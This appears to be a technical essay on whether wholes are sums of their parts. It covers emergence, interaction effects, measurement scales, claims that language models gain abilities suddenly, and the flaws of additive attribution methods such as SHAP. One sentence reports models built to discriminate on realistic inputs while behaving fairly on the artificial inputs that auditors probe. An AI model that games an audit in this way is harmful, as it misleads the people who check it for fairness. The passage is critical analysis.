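The first system is a weight that swings without friction on a light, rigid rod of length L. If θ is the rod's angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, then

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ,

where the two dashes mean acceleration. The sine makes the system nonlinear. Moving the weight from 30° to 60°, for example, multiplies the pull back towards the middle by 1.73 instead of 2. Large swings therefore take longer than small ones, by about 18% if the weight starts at 90°. But there is no obvious emergence here, and an exact formula gives the angle at any later time.

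The second system is a row of two equal masses, m, between two walls. One spring joins the masses to each other, and two more join them to the walls. All three springs have the same stiffness, k. If x and y are the distances of the masses from their resting positions, measured in the same direction, then

mx″ = −2kx + ky

my″ = kx − 2ky.

Both equations are linear. The masses affect each other through the middle spring, so they interact in the everyday sense, but not in the statistical sense, because the force on each mass is a term in x plus a term in y.

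Adding the equations gives m(x + y)″ = −k(x + y), and subtracting them gives m(x − y)″ = −3k(x − y). The sum therefore oscillates at an angular frequency of √(k/m), and the difference at √(3k/m). In the slower mode, the masses move in the same direction and the middle spring keeps its length. In the faster mode, they move in opposite directions and the middle spring adds to the force on both. If one mass were held still, the other would oscillate at √(2k/m), which is neither of these frequencies, so the modes are properties of the pair even though the system is linear.

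Applying each account to the two systems gives these results:

| Account | Pendulum (nonlinear) | Two masses (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Bedau | Not weakly emergent, because a formula gives its future | Modes are nominally emergent but not weakly emergent, because a formula gives their future |
| Berenstain | Not weakly emergent, for the same reason | Not weakly emergent, although the motion has a pattern |
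| Wilson | No if the weight is a single point, but plausibly yes if it consists of atoms | No for the complete pair, but arguably yes for x + y alone |
| Bishop | No case for top-down constraint, because no large-scale structure forms | No clear case, because the modes don't affect each other and his argument concerns nonlinear systems |

On Wilson's account, a real pendulum is plausibly emergent in this weaker sense because one can predict its swing without knowing the state of every atom, as with Emery's coffee mug. This doesn't depend on the sine, because the atoms matter just as little for very small swings, where sin θ is almost equal to θ and the pendulum is almost linear.

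Her account is harder to apply to the masses. Describing them by x + y and x − y still takes two coordinates, so the pair loses no degrees of freedom. But x + y follows its own law, and you can predict it from its present value and rate of change without knowing x − y. Whether that makes x + y a higher-level feature depends on how one separates levels, and Wilson offers two methods. The first puts simple combinations of lower-level features at the lower level, and a sum of two positions is probably simple enough to count. The second puts a combination there only if the lower-level laws can operate on it. The laws for the individual masses need both x and y, so by this method x + y would be higher-level.

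Nonlinearity is therefore not sufficient for weak emergence on Bedau's account, since the pendulum and *Spreading Life* are both nonlinear but not weakly emergent. It does seem to be necessary for systems with a fixed, finite number of parts and an unchanging rule, because a linear system of that kind always has a short cut. On Wilson's account, nonlinearity isn't necessary. Her charged sphere obeys a linear theory, in which the total electric field is exactly the sum of the fields of the individual charges. The charges inside the metal can be ignored because their contributions add up to zero.

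## Does additivity depend on the parts and the scale chosen?

The two masses in the last example affect each other's motion, but x + y and x − y change independently of each other. Any test of whether a whole is the sum of its parts therefore depends on what we choose as the parts and the scale on which we add them.

### Four conditions

William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, built the choice of parts into his account of emergence. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats a system's property as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised. A property that doesn't depend on this is aggregative. He sets out four conditions for aggregativity in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006):

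1. Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, makes no difference. The activity of a gene fails this condition, because it depends on whether the gene sits downstream from a control sequence.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property. The stability of a stone arch fails, because the arch falls if someone takes out one stone.
3. Taking the system apart and putting it back together makes no difference. The stability of a pile of rocks fails, because the same rocks may not balance when someone rebuilds the pile.
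4. The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, fails. Its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently together than they would separately.

The mass of a heap of stones meets all four conditions, but few other properties do. Volume fails because salt water takes up less room than the salt and the water did separately. Even mass is not always exactly additive. The philosopher Max Kistler, who supplies the gene and arch examples in *The Material Mind*, points out that a solid object has slightly less mass than its atoms would have separately, because energy leaves when the atoms bind. A hydrogen atom has about one part in 70 million less mass than a separate proton and electron. The totals match if one counts mass and energy together, as Wimsatt does.

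On this definition emergence is common and not mysterious. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, made by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts oscillates by itself, but an engineer can calculate the circuit's frequency from the parts and their wiring. Wimsatt therefore considers emergence compatible with reduction, meaning a mechanistic explanation of the whole in terms of its parts and their interactions. Broad would have denied that the oscillator was emergent, since its behaviour is deducible, and it isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either. Even the AND unit is emergent by Wimsatt's standard, because its inputs interact cooperatively.

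Kistler objects that a property can meet the first three conditions and still be emergent. A quartz crystal stays transparent if some of its molecules change places or go missing, but a single molecule isn't transparent. He also thinks that interaction between parts isn't enough for emergence, because the stones in a heap attract one another by gravity and the heap's mass is still aggregative. Here Kistler seems to overlook that Wimsatt's wording covers only interactions that affect the property. Kistler instead proposes that a property is emergent when the law that determines it from the parts is nonlinear.

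### Genes or chromosomes?

Whether a property meets Wimsatt's conditions can depend on how one divides the system into parts. His main example is the frequency of different gene combinations in a population's sperm and eggs.

Suppose two genes are close together on the same chromosome. One has versions A and a, and the other has versions B and b. In one population, half of these chromosomes carry A with B and the other half carry a with b. Each version has a frequency of 1/2, so multiplying the gene frequencies gives a predicted share of 1/4 for sperm and eggs with both A and B. The true share is nearly 1/2, because genes this close together are usually inherited together. In a second population, all four combinations are equally common. Its gene frequencies are the same, but the share with both A and B is 1/4, as predicted.

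So the answer depends on how the genes are arranged as well as on their frequencies. The calculation works much better with whole chromosomes as the parts. A sperm or egg carries one copy of each chromosome, and in a well-mixed population the frequency of any combination is the product of the chromosomes' frequencies. Wimsatt adds that even this is an approximation, because if certain chromosomes start out together more often than by chance, each generation of random mating closes only half the remaining gap to the expected frequencies.

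Scientists look for divisions that come close to meeting the conditions, and Wimsatt thinks they then tend to treat the resulting parts as the natural ones. He thinks this helps them find good parts but also leads to mistakes, because people forget the special circumstances in which those parts came close to meeting the conditions.

An equation can look aggregative when the property it describes isn't. Wimsatt takes an example from the biologist Richard Levins, who had two formulas for an organism's fitness in a patchy environment. Suppose an insect has a fitness of 0.9 in warm places and 0.1 in cold ones, and there are equal amounts of each. If the patches are tiny compared with the insect, it experiences something like the average, and its fitness is 0.5. If they are large, it has to survive each patch in turn, so Levins multiplies instead of adding, which gives 0.9^½ × 0.1^½ = 0.3. Neither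 formula has a term for the arrangement of the patches, but fitness still depends on it, because gathering many small patches into a few large ones changes which formula applies.

### Variables that make a function additive

The product xy fails the four-corner test for x and y. Yet

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

If u = x + y and v = x − y, then xy = u²/4 − v²/4, which is a term in u plus a term in v. For a rectangle with sides x and y, the area is the square of the average side minus the square of half the difference between the sides. A 6 by 4 rectangle, for example, has an area of 5² − 1² = 24. Describing the rectangle by its two sides is no more correct than describing it by their sum and difference.

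Changing variables can also create an interaction. The function x² involves only x, but substituting x = (u + v)/2 turns it into u²/4 + uv/2 + v²/4, where the middle term is an interaction between u and v. Whether a function contains an interaction therefore depends on the variables used to express it.

We can remove any interaction by defining a new variable, such as w = xy, and writing the function as w. This explains nothing, because working out w was the whole problem. An additive description is informative only if the new variables are restricted in some way. We might, for example, require that they be chosen before we know which function they have to represent, but surprisingly, even that restriction is too loose.

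In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert conjectured that some continuous functions of three variables cannot be built from continuous functions of two. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved him wrong, and Kolmogorov showed that functions of one variable are enough if one can also add. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, give the exact statement. For every continuous function f of n variables, each between 0 and 1,

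f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Φ₀(z₀) + Φ₁(z₁) + … + Φ₂ₙ(z₂ₙ),

where each derived variable is itself a sum,

z_q = φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,n}(xₙ).

Every Φ and every φ is a continuous function of one variable, and only the outer functions Φ depend on f. The inner functions φ are fixed, so when n = 2, every continuous function of x and y is additive across the same five derived variables.

The derived variables may be too irregular to explain anything, even though the theorem by itself seems to eliminate interactions. Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, compares the inner functions to the Cantor function, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although it is flat almost everywhere. The outer function can vary wildly even if f is smooth.

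He shows why with a simpler construction that isn't continuous. If x = 0.27 and y = 0.81, interleaving their digits gives 0.2871, which is the sum of a term in x and a term in y, 0.2070 + 0.0801. Both inputs can be recovered from this number, so a single outer function can decode it and return xy, or any other function of x and y. The derived variable only stores the inputs, and the outer function has to compute the result from them. The outer function can also jump after a tiny change in its input. When the interleaved number rises from 0.499999 to 0.500000, the inputs change from 0.499 and 0.999 to 0.5 and 0, so xy drops from about 0.5 to 0.

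Researchers have nevertheless built neural networks inspired by the theorem, in which the connections between units carry adjustable curves instead of simple weights. These networks depart from Kolmogorov's construction by learning smooth curves from data and often using more layers. *Singularity Formation* (2026) acknowledges that the theorem long seemed useless in practice, but argues for more optimism because most functions in science and daily life are smooth and combine only a few variables at each step. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't imply it. Noorizadegan and colleagues report that any advantage over ordinary networks depends strongly on the problem. Experiments are also needed to determine whether a trained network has simple derived variables of its own, which would make better parts than its units.

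### Probabilities and log-odds

Even when everyone agrees on the parts, whether a property is additive can depend on the scale used to measure it. If one amplifier multiplies a signal's power by 10 and the next multiplies it by 100, together they multiply it by 1,000. In decibels, a logarithmic scale, the same gains add up to 10 + 20 = 30. Wimsatt counts this property as aggregative and remarks that aggregativity doesn't literally mean additivity. He also notes that the example assumes the amplifiers are connected one after another and that each is perfectly linear over the whole range of signals. Real amplifiers don't respond to very weak signals and run out of power on strong ones, so their order affects the total.

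Probabilities can also be expressed on another scale, log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose two factors, x and y, are each either absent (0) or present (1), and the log-odds of some event are −4 + 3x + 3y.

| x | y | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 |
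| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.881 |

The four-corner calculation gives 2 + 1 + 1 − 4 = 0 for the log-odds, so the effects add exactly. For the probabilities it gives 0.881 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.018 = 0.361. Either factor alone raises the probability by 25 percentage points, but adding it when the other is already present raises the probability by 61 points.

The best scale depends on the purpose. If the event is an illness, a hospital planning its beds needs probabilities, because the expected number of patients is proportional to them. Someone studying the mechanism might prefer log-odds. A unit in a neural network can work the same way, with weights of 3 and 3, a bias of −4 and a curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. The interaction then comes from the final conversion, as it came from ReLU in the AND unit.

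No such change of scale can make XOR additive. Suppose T is a strictly increasing function, so that a larger output always gets a larger value. If T made XOR additive, the four-corner calculation would give

T(0) − T(1) − T(1) + T(0) = 0,

and therefore T(0) = T(1). But T(0) must be less than T(1), so no such T exists. The reason is that switching on x raises the output of XOR when y is off and lowers it when y is on. A strictly increasing rescaling can stretch or squeeze these changes but can't reverse either of them.

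Rescaling cannot make the AND unit additive either, since T(1) − T(0) − T(0) + T(0) is greater than 0. But this depends on three of its outputs being exactly equal. If the outputs were 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 1, rescaling them to 0, 1, 1 and 2 would make them additive. Small changes like these would not make XOR additive on any scale, because x would still have opposite effects depending on the other input. Because real measurements are never exact, an effect that reverses is much firmer evidence of an interaction than one that only grows.

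XOR becomes additive with a different choice of parts. When x and y are each 0 or 1, XOR equals (x − y)², which depends only on the single variable x − y.

This is a problem for Kistler, who wants a law's nonlinearity to mark a difference in the world, not just in our knowledge. One of his examples is two protons that share an electron. The formula for their energy, like the one Heitler and London started from, is additive across pairs of particles, but Kistler calls it non-additive because it isn't the sum of the formulas for the separate bodies.

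Kistler addresses the problem of scale when he replies to Kronz and Tiehen, who object that quantum mechanics combines independent systems by multiplying, not adding. He answers that the multiplication follows from an addition. When two systems don't interact, their Hamiltonians, or energy operators, add. The operators that carry the systems' states forward in time are exponentials of the Hamiltonians, so they multiply. Kistler treats the Hamiltonian as the right quantity to examine because it determines how the system changes. This is a good reason for preferring one scale, but it comes from quantum mechanics, so anyone who applies his criterion to brains or networks needs another reason.

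### Reaction times, memory and mutations

Experimental psychologists have long faced this choice. In 1969 Saul Sternberg proposed the additive-factors method, which uses reaction times to work out the stages of a mental process. Suppose people have to say whether a digit on a screen belongs to a list they have memorised. If they identify the digit and then search the list, blurring the digit should slow only the first step and lengthening the list should slow only the second, so the two delays should add. If the delays don't add, blurring and list length probably affect at least one stage in common.

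If an answer normally takes 400 milliseconds, but 450 with a blurred digit, 500 with a longer list and 550 with both, the two delays add up. The effects aren't additive if the times are converted to logarithms, because 400 × 550 is less than 450 × 500. Sternberg had reason to use milliseconds, because the durations of successive stages add up to the total time. If the stages overlap, their durations no longer add up to the total.

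Test scores seldom have such a natural scale. Geoffrey Loftus argued in 1978 that many interactions in memory experiments are removable, meaning that some strictly increasing rescaling would eliminate them. Suppose that over a week one group's recall falls from 95% to 88% and another's falls from 50% to 27%. The second group seems to forget faster, since it loses 23 points and the first loses 7. In log-odds, however, both groups lose about 1. If psychologists know only that stronger memories lead to better recall, but not the curve relating the two, they can't tell which group's memories weakened more. An interaction that reverses an effect, as in XOR, isn't removable.

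Geneticists call an interaction between mutations epistasis. In models of global epistasis, each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, such as the stability of a protein, and a single curve converts this trait into the measured value. In these models, much of the epistasis comes from the curve. Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin described in 2018 how to estimate the trait and the curve together from data on many mutants.

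Protein stability is an example of how the curve can produce interactions. In the simplest model of folding, a protein is either folded or unfolded, and the energy difference between these states is proportional to the log-odds that it is folded. If the log-odds are 5 for the normal protein and each of two mutations subtracts 3, the share of folded protein is 99% without mutations, 88% with one and 27% with both. Either mutation alone lowers the share by 11 percentage points, but the two together lower it by 72, even though their effects on the energy add exactly.

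This approach has two advantages over rescaling a single table of four results. Physics gives an independent reason for the scale, and one curve has to fit many mutants at once. Many tables of four will become additive on some scale, so finding such a scale proves little. If the same curve also accounts for the non-additivity in combinations that the geneticists didn't use to fit it, they have better evidence that the hidden trait is real. Any non-additivity that the curve doesn't explain is epistasis between particular mutations. If the curve always rises, it can't fully explain a mutation that helps in one protein and harms in a slightly different one.

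### Do language models gain abilities suddenly?

A related dispute concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that models typically do no better than chance at such tasks up to a certain scale and then improve sharply. Its examples include multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks.

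Emergence in this sense concerns how performance changes as models grow, not whether a whole has features its parts lack. But it depends on the choice of scale in much the same way. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

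| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token, p, from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 percentage points to the score, p¹⁰. A slightly smaller increase, from 0.90 to 0.99, adds more than 55. The tokens interact, because getting one more right matters only if the others are right too. On a logarithmic scale their contributions add, since the logarithm of p¹⁰ is ten times the logarithm of p.

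A pass mark can have a similar effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general form in which a model of scale s has a continuous score Z, and the test measures only the probability that Z exceeds some threshold. If a model's score varies little between attempts, a small improvement that takes the score past the threshold can raise this probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the sudden improvements in Wei's paper were of this kind. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the jumps largely disappear under continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigns to the correct answer or the edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one).

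The strict measure is sometimes the right one, though. A phone number with one wrong digit out of ten is useless. The number of useful answers can therefore rise suddenly even if nothing inside the model has changed suddenly.

Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), replied more directly. Instead of relating abilities to model size, they related them to pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during its main training. They found that abilities appear when the loss falls to a threshold, and that the threshold remains under continuous measures. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. If they are right, the choice of measure can't explain every case. But their definition no longer requires the change to be sudden or unpredictable, which is what Schaeffer and his colleagues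 had disputed.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at the same point in training, including the models' vocabulary and word length. None of these measures has a pass/fail threshold, so this is a reasonable answer to the objection about metrics. But it supports a different claim from Wei's, because it follows small models through training instead of comparing models of different sizes, and it measures the statistics of their text, not their ability to reason or translate.

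Forecasting has also improved. *Forecasting Downstream Performance* describes PassUntil, a method that can measure very small chances of success and use smaller models to predict a larger model's chance of solving a particular problem. Ordinary tests can miss such small chances. For example, a model that gets each token right half the time would get all ten tokens of an answer right only about once in 1,000 attempts, so a 100-question test would probably record a zero. The paper also describes DataDecide, a set of experiments with 25 collections of training text. With continuous measures, results on several standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming were over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing power. This is strong evidence against the view that these abilities are generally unpredictable, though it doesn't rule out exceptions.

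A continuous, strictly increasing rescaling can make a steep rise look gradual, but it can't remove a true jump or the reversal in XOR. Researchers have only a limited number of models to compare, so they may be unable to tell a jump from a steep rise. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends not only changing the metric but also varying the prompts, separating easy problems from hard ones, and looking for measures of progress inside the model that start to change before the visible improvement.

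## What do additive attribution methods report when inputs interact?

A change of variables or scale can sometimes remove an interaction, but people who want to explain a model's output usually have to work with the original inputs. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know how much her income and credit score each counted. Several popular attribution methods give each input a share, and the shares add up exactly to the difference between the output and a baseline. This is possible for any function, including AND and XOR.

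### Dividing the credit

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. To apply it to a model, treat the inputs as players and write v(S) for the output when only the inputs in the set S are present. Start with every input absent, add them one at a time, and record how much each one changes the output. The changes must sum to the whole difference between "all present" and "none present", just as the steps of a staircase sum to its height. If the inputs interact, the size of a step depends on the order, so Shapley averaged over every possible order. With n inputs, the share of input i is

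φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change that i then makes.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the axioms that single out this way of dividing the total:

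- Symmetry: two inputs that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if one model is the sum of two others, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two.

Additivity in this sense is about adding whole models together, such as the trees in a forest. It doesn't require any model to be additive across its inputs.

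Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the rule into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They define v(S) as the model's average output given the values of the inputs in S, and they write the explanation as a small model of its own,

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where each z is 1 if an input is present and 0 if it is absent. This formula agrees with the original model when all the inputs are present and when none are. In between, nothing forces it to agree.

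Lundberg and Lee also claimed that the symmetry axiom was redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a counterexample. Always adding the inputs of x₁x₂x₃ in the same order gives the last input all the credit but still satisfies the remaining conditions. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness with a symmetry condition restored.

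### Slopes and fitted lines

Integrated gradients computes each input's score from slopes. Scoring an input only by the slope at its current value can miss its effect, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so x would get no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

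Their solution is to move in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and average the slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

The attributions then sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up all the small changes along a path gives the total change. For the AND unit, ReLU(x + y − 1), the path from (0,0) to (1,1) passes through points (α, α). The slope for each input is 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, so x and y each get ½.

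LIME instead makes altered copies of the input with some parts switched off, runs the model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. As Lundberg and Lee note, LIME's usual settings don't guarantee that the attributions sum to the output. For example, if all four cases of AND get equal weight, the best-fitting formula is −¼ + ½x + ½y, which gives ¾ at (1,1) instead of 1.

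Lundberg and Lee found weights that make the fitted coefficients equal to Shapley values. These weights are infinite when all inputs are present and when all are absent, so the fit has to be exact in those two cases. For AND, the formula becomes ½x + ½y, which is now correct at (1,1) but gives ½ at (1,0) and (0,1), where the true output is 0. The interaction now causes error only in these last two cases, which the attribution doesn't report.

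### Four functions, two sets of numbers

Suppose both inputs are 1 and the baseline is (0,0).

| x | y | AND | OR | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values of x and y | | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |

For AND, x adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. For OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second. For the average, it adds ½ either way. For XOR, it adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second.

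The attributions of ½ and ½ describe only the average effect of removing an input. Removing x reduces the output to 0 with AND and leaves it unchanged with OR, but a user who sees ½ and ½ will probably conclude that removing x would halve the output. With XOR, changing either input flips the output, but a user who sees 0 and 0 will probably conclude that the model ignores both inputs. A function that always returns 0 gets the same attributions.

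A different average wouldn't help, because the inputs play identical roles in all four functions. Symmetry therefore requires equal shares, and the shares must sum to f(1,1) − f(0,0), so each input gets half of that difference. More generally, the sum of two Shapley values is f(1,1) − f(0,0), and the difference between them is f(1,0) − f(0,1). The Shapley values don't determine f(1,0) + f(0,1), which is needed for the four-corner calculation that does separate the functions (it gives 1, −1, 0 and −2).

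People do infer that an input has no effect when its attribution is near zero, although XOR is a counterexample. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The rule may have had no effect in those trials, but the Shapley values don't show that.

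*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant inputs and non-zero for irrelevant ones. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) explains that an input is relevant if it appears in at least one irreducible rule for the prediction. For XOR at (1,1), the only such rule is "x = 1 and y = 1", so both inputs are relevant. The same paper proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions of any number of variables.

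### Absent compared with what?

The zeros for XOR also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (1,0), x hasn't changed, so y gets the whole difference of −1. One can also average the attributions over several baselines, which gives the following shares for x and y at (1,1):

| Baseline | AND | OR | Average | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, ½ | 0, −1 |
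| (0,0) or (1,1), equally often | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | 0, 0 |
| All four, equally often | ⅜, ⅜ | ⅛, ⅛ | ¼, ¼ | −¼, −¼ |

Sundararajan and Najmi use AND to compare the last two rows. In both, each input has a 50% chance of being 1. The total credit is ½ in the third row, where the inputs always match, and ¾ in the fourth, where they are independent.

The numbers in the last row differ between the four functions only because the functions' average outputs differ. They still don't show whether the inputs interact, because the additive function ¾x + ¾y − ½ gets ⅜ and ⅜, the same as AND.

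When inputs are correlated, the attributions also depend on how an input is removed. Interventional removal fills in an absent input without regard to the remaining inputs, while conditional removal averages only over cases that agree with them. Suppose a model returns x, where x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and y always equals x. At (1,1), interventional removal gives x a share of ½ and y nothing. Conditional removal gives each of them ¼, because knowing either input is enough to determine the output.

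This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of its ten inputs. Conditional removal still gave those seven non-zero attributions. When the researchers took the averages directly from the training data, all the inputs got equal shares for any patient whose value for every input was unique, because any single input identified that patient. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data gave body mass index and sex identical attributions.

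Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. Giving credit to an unused input can be useful if it exposes a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race. But the shares then depend on which inputs the analyst lists. Suppose a model computes x AND y, where the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, so that x and y get ⅜ each. If the analyst also lists an exact copy of y, their formulas give x 5/12 and y and its copy ⅙ each. x now looks more than twice as important as y, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

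Interventional removal avoids this by feeding the model combinations of inputs that never occur. For example, if a third input is always the product of the first two, replacing it independently will nearly always break that rule. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others built models that discriminate on realistic cases but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

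### Can attributions predict the effect of a change?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor guide to action even when the inputs are independent. If a model multiplies d independent inputs that each average 0, every input gets the same Shapley value, f(x)/d. With inputs of 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each input gets ½, although adding 1 to the first input would raise the output by 10 and adding 1 to the second by only 0.1.

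Suppose a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where its only input, x, has mean 0 and variance 1. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, and the average score is 0, so x gets an attribution of +2. That person might conclude that raising x further would help, but the score is already at its maximum.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a much more general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and "linear", including SHAP and integrated gradients. They use "linear" to mean that if a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

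If a function has only one input, with value 1 and baseline 0, completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0). For f(x) = x, this is 1. It is also 1 for a function that starts at 0, rises at a rate of 2 until x = 0.75, and then falls at the same rate to reach 1 at x = 1. The two functions get the same attribution even though the first is rising near x = 1 and the second is falling. More generally, one can give a function any attribution by changing it outside the neighbourhood that interests the user, while leaving its behaviour inside that neighbourhood the same.

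The theorem expresses this as a limit on tests. A user may want to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling, from the attribution alone. The user's chances of being right about the hardest model of each kind add up to at most 1, and tossing a coin without looking at the attribution already gives ½ + ½.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the input varies continuously around the point of interest, and some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to inputs with only two values, like those in the tables above. Second, the class of possible models can combine the local behaviour with straight pieces and bends elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, but linear models can't, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

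A function of one input can't contain an interaction, so the failure in the one-input example comes from curvature alone. Attributions can therefore mislead people about a nonlinear model even when it is additive across its inputs.

A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that attributions work better on most trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. They then checked these predictions by varying the input by up to 10% of its range in each direction. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to chance on the images.

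This is good evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients to predict the effects of small changes, but weaker evidence against using them for larger changes. The image experiments were also a harsh test, because each pixel was a separate input and people rarely care about one pixel.

SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem shows how little those properties guarantee. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) overstates the result by describing it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to that description, arguing that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete.

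### A summary of what?

Defenders can reply that these tests evaluate attributions on the wrong question. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the slope is correctly 0, since a small change in x does nothing. Integrated gradients correctly gives x an attribution of 1, since the output rose by 1 between the baseline and the input. Someone who wants to know why the output is 1 instead of 0 needs the attribution rather than the slope.

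Sundararajan and Najmi describe attributions as "a kind of forced linearization" and see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, a baseline with her age keeps age out of the explanation, since she can't change it. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most when people use the model's score as a quantity, such as an insurance premium.

SHAP explains why an output differs from the average output. Kumar and colleagues argue that this comparison is often odd, because there may be no case that has the average output, and nobody may have expected it. They also cite a study by Kaur and others, which found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready to use.

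The defence works best when someone has to divide a total, as when several people share a bill, and accepts Shapley's conditions as fair. It works less well when the aim is to understand a mechanism, because "x contributed ½" depends partly on the model and partly on the rule for splitting joint effects, and a user can't tell from the number how much comes from each.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) makes this more precise. It calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model might be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if all you know is that the model is a decision tree, and gradients are uninformative if all you know is that it is differentiable. The four functions show why prior knowledge matters. If you know that a function of two binary inputs is additive and returns 0 at (0,0), you can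 work out every output from shares of ½ and ½. If you don't know that it is additive, f(1,0) could be any value, as long as f(0,1) is the same.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution depends on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the choices behind it. The checklist would help readers notice when two studies used different baselines, but it wouldn't recover an interaction that the attributions leave out.

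Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question and then running the model to answer it. For the four functions, two more runs, at (1,0) and (0,1), are enough. Larger models take many more. By their calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels with over 90% reliability and no false alarms, given a limit on how fast the output can change.

### Models that are additive by design

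Another option is to build a model that additive explanations describe accurately. A standard neural additive model passes each input through its own small network and adds the outputs and a constant, giving h₁(x₁) + … + hₙ(xₙ) + c. Each network can learn a complicated curve, but none receives more than one input.

With such a model, the user can look at the curves directly. For the score 2 − (x − 1)², the curve would peak at x = 1, so the user could see that raising x past 1 lowers the score. An attribution is the difference between two points on a curve, and it doesn't depend on the values of the other inputs.

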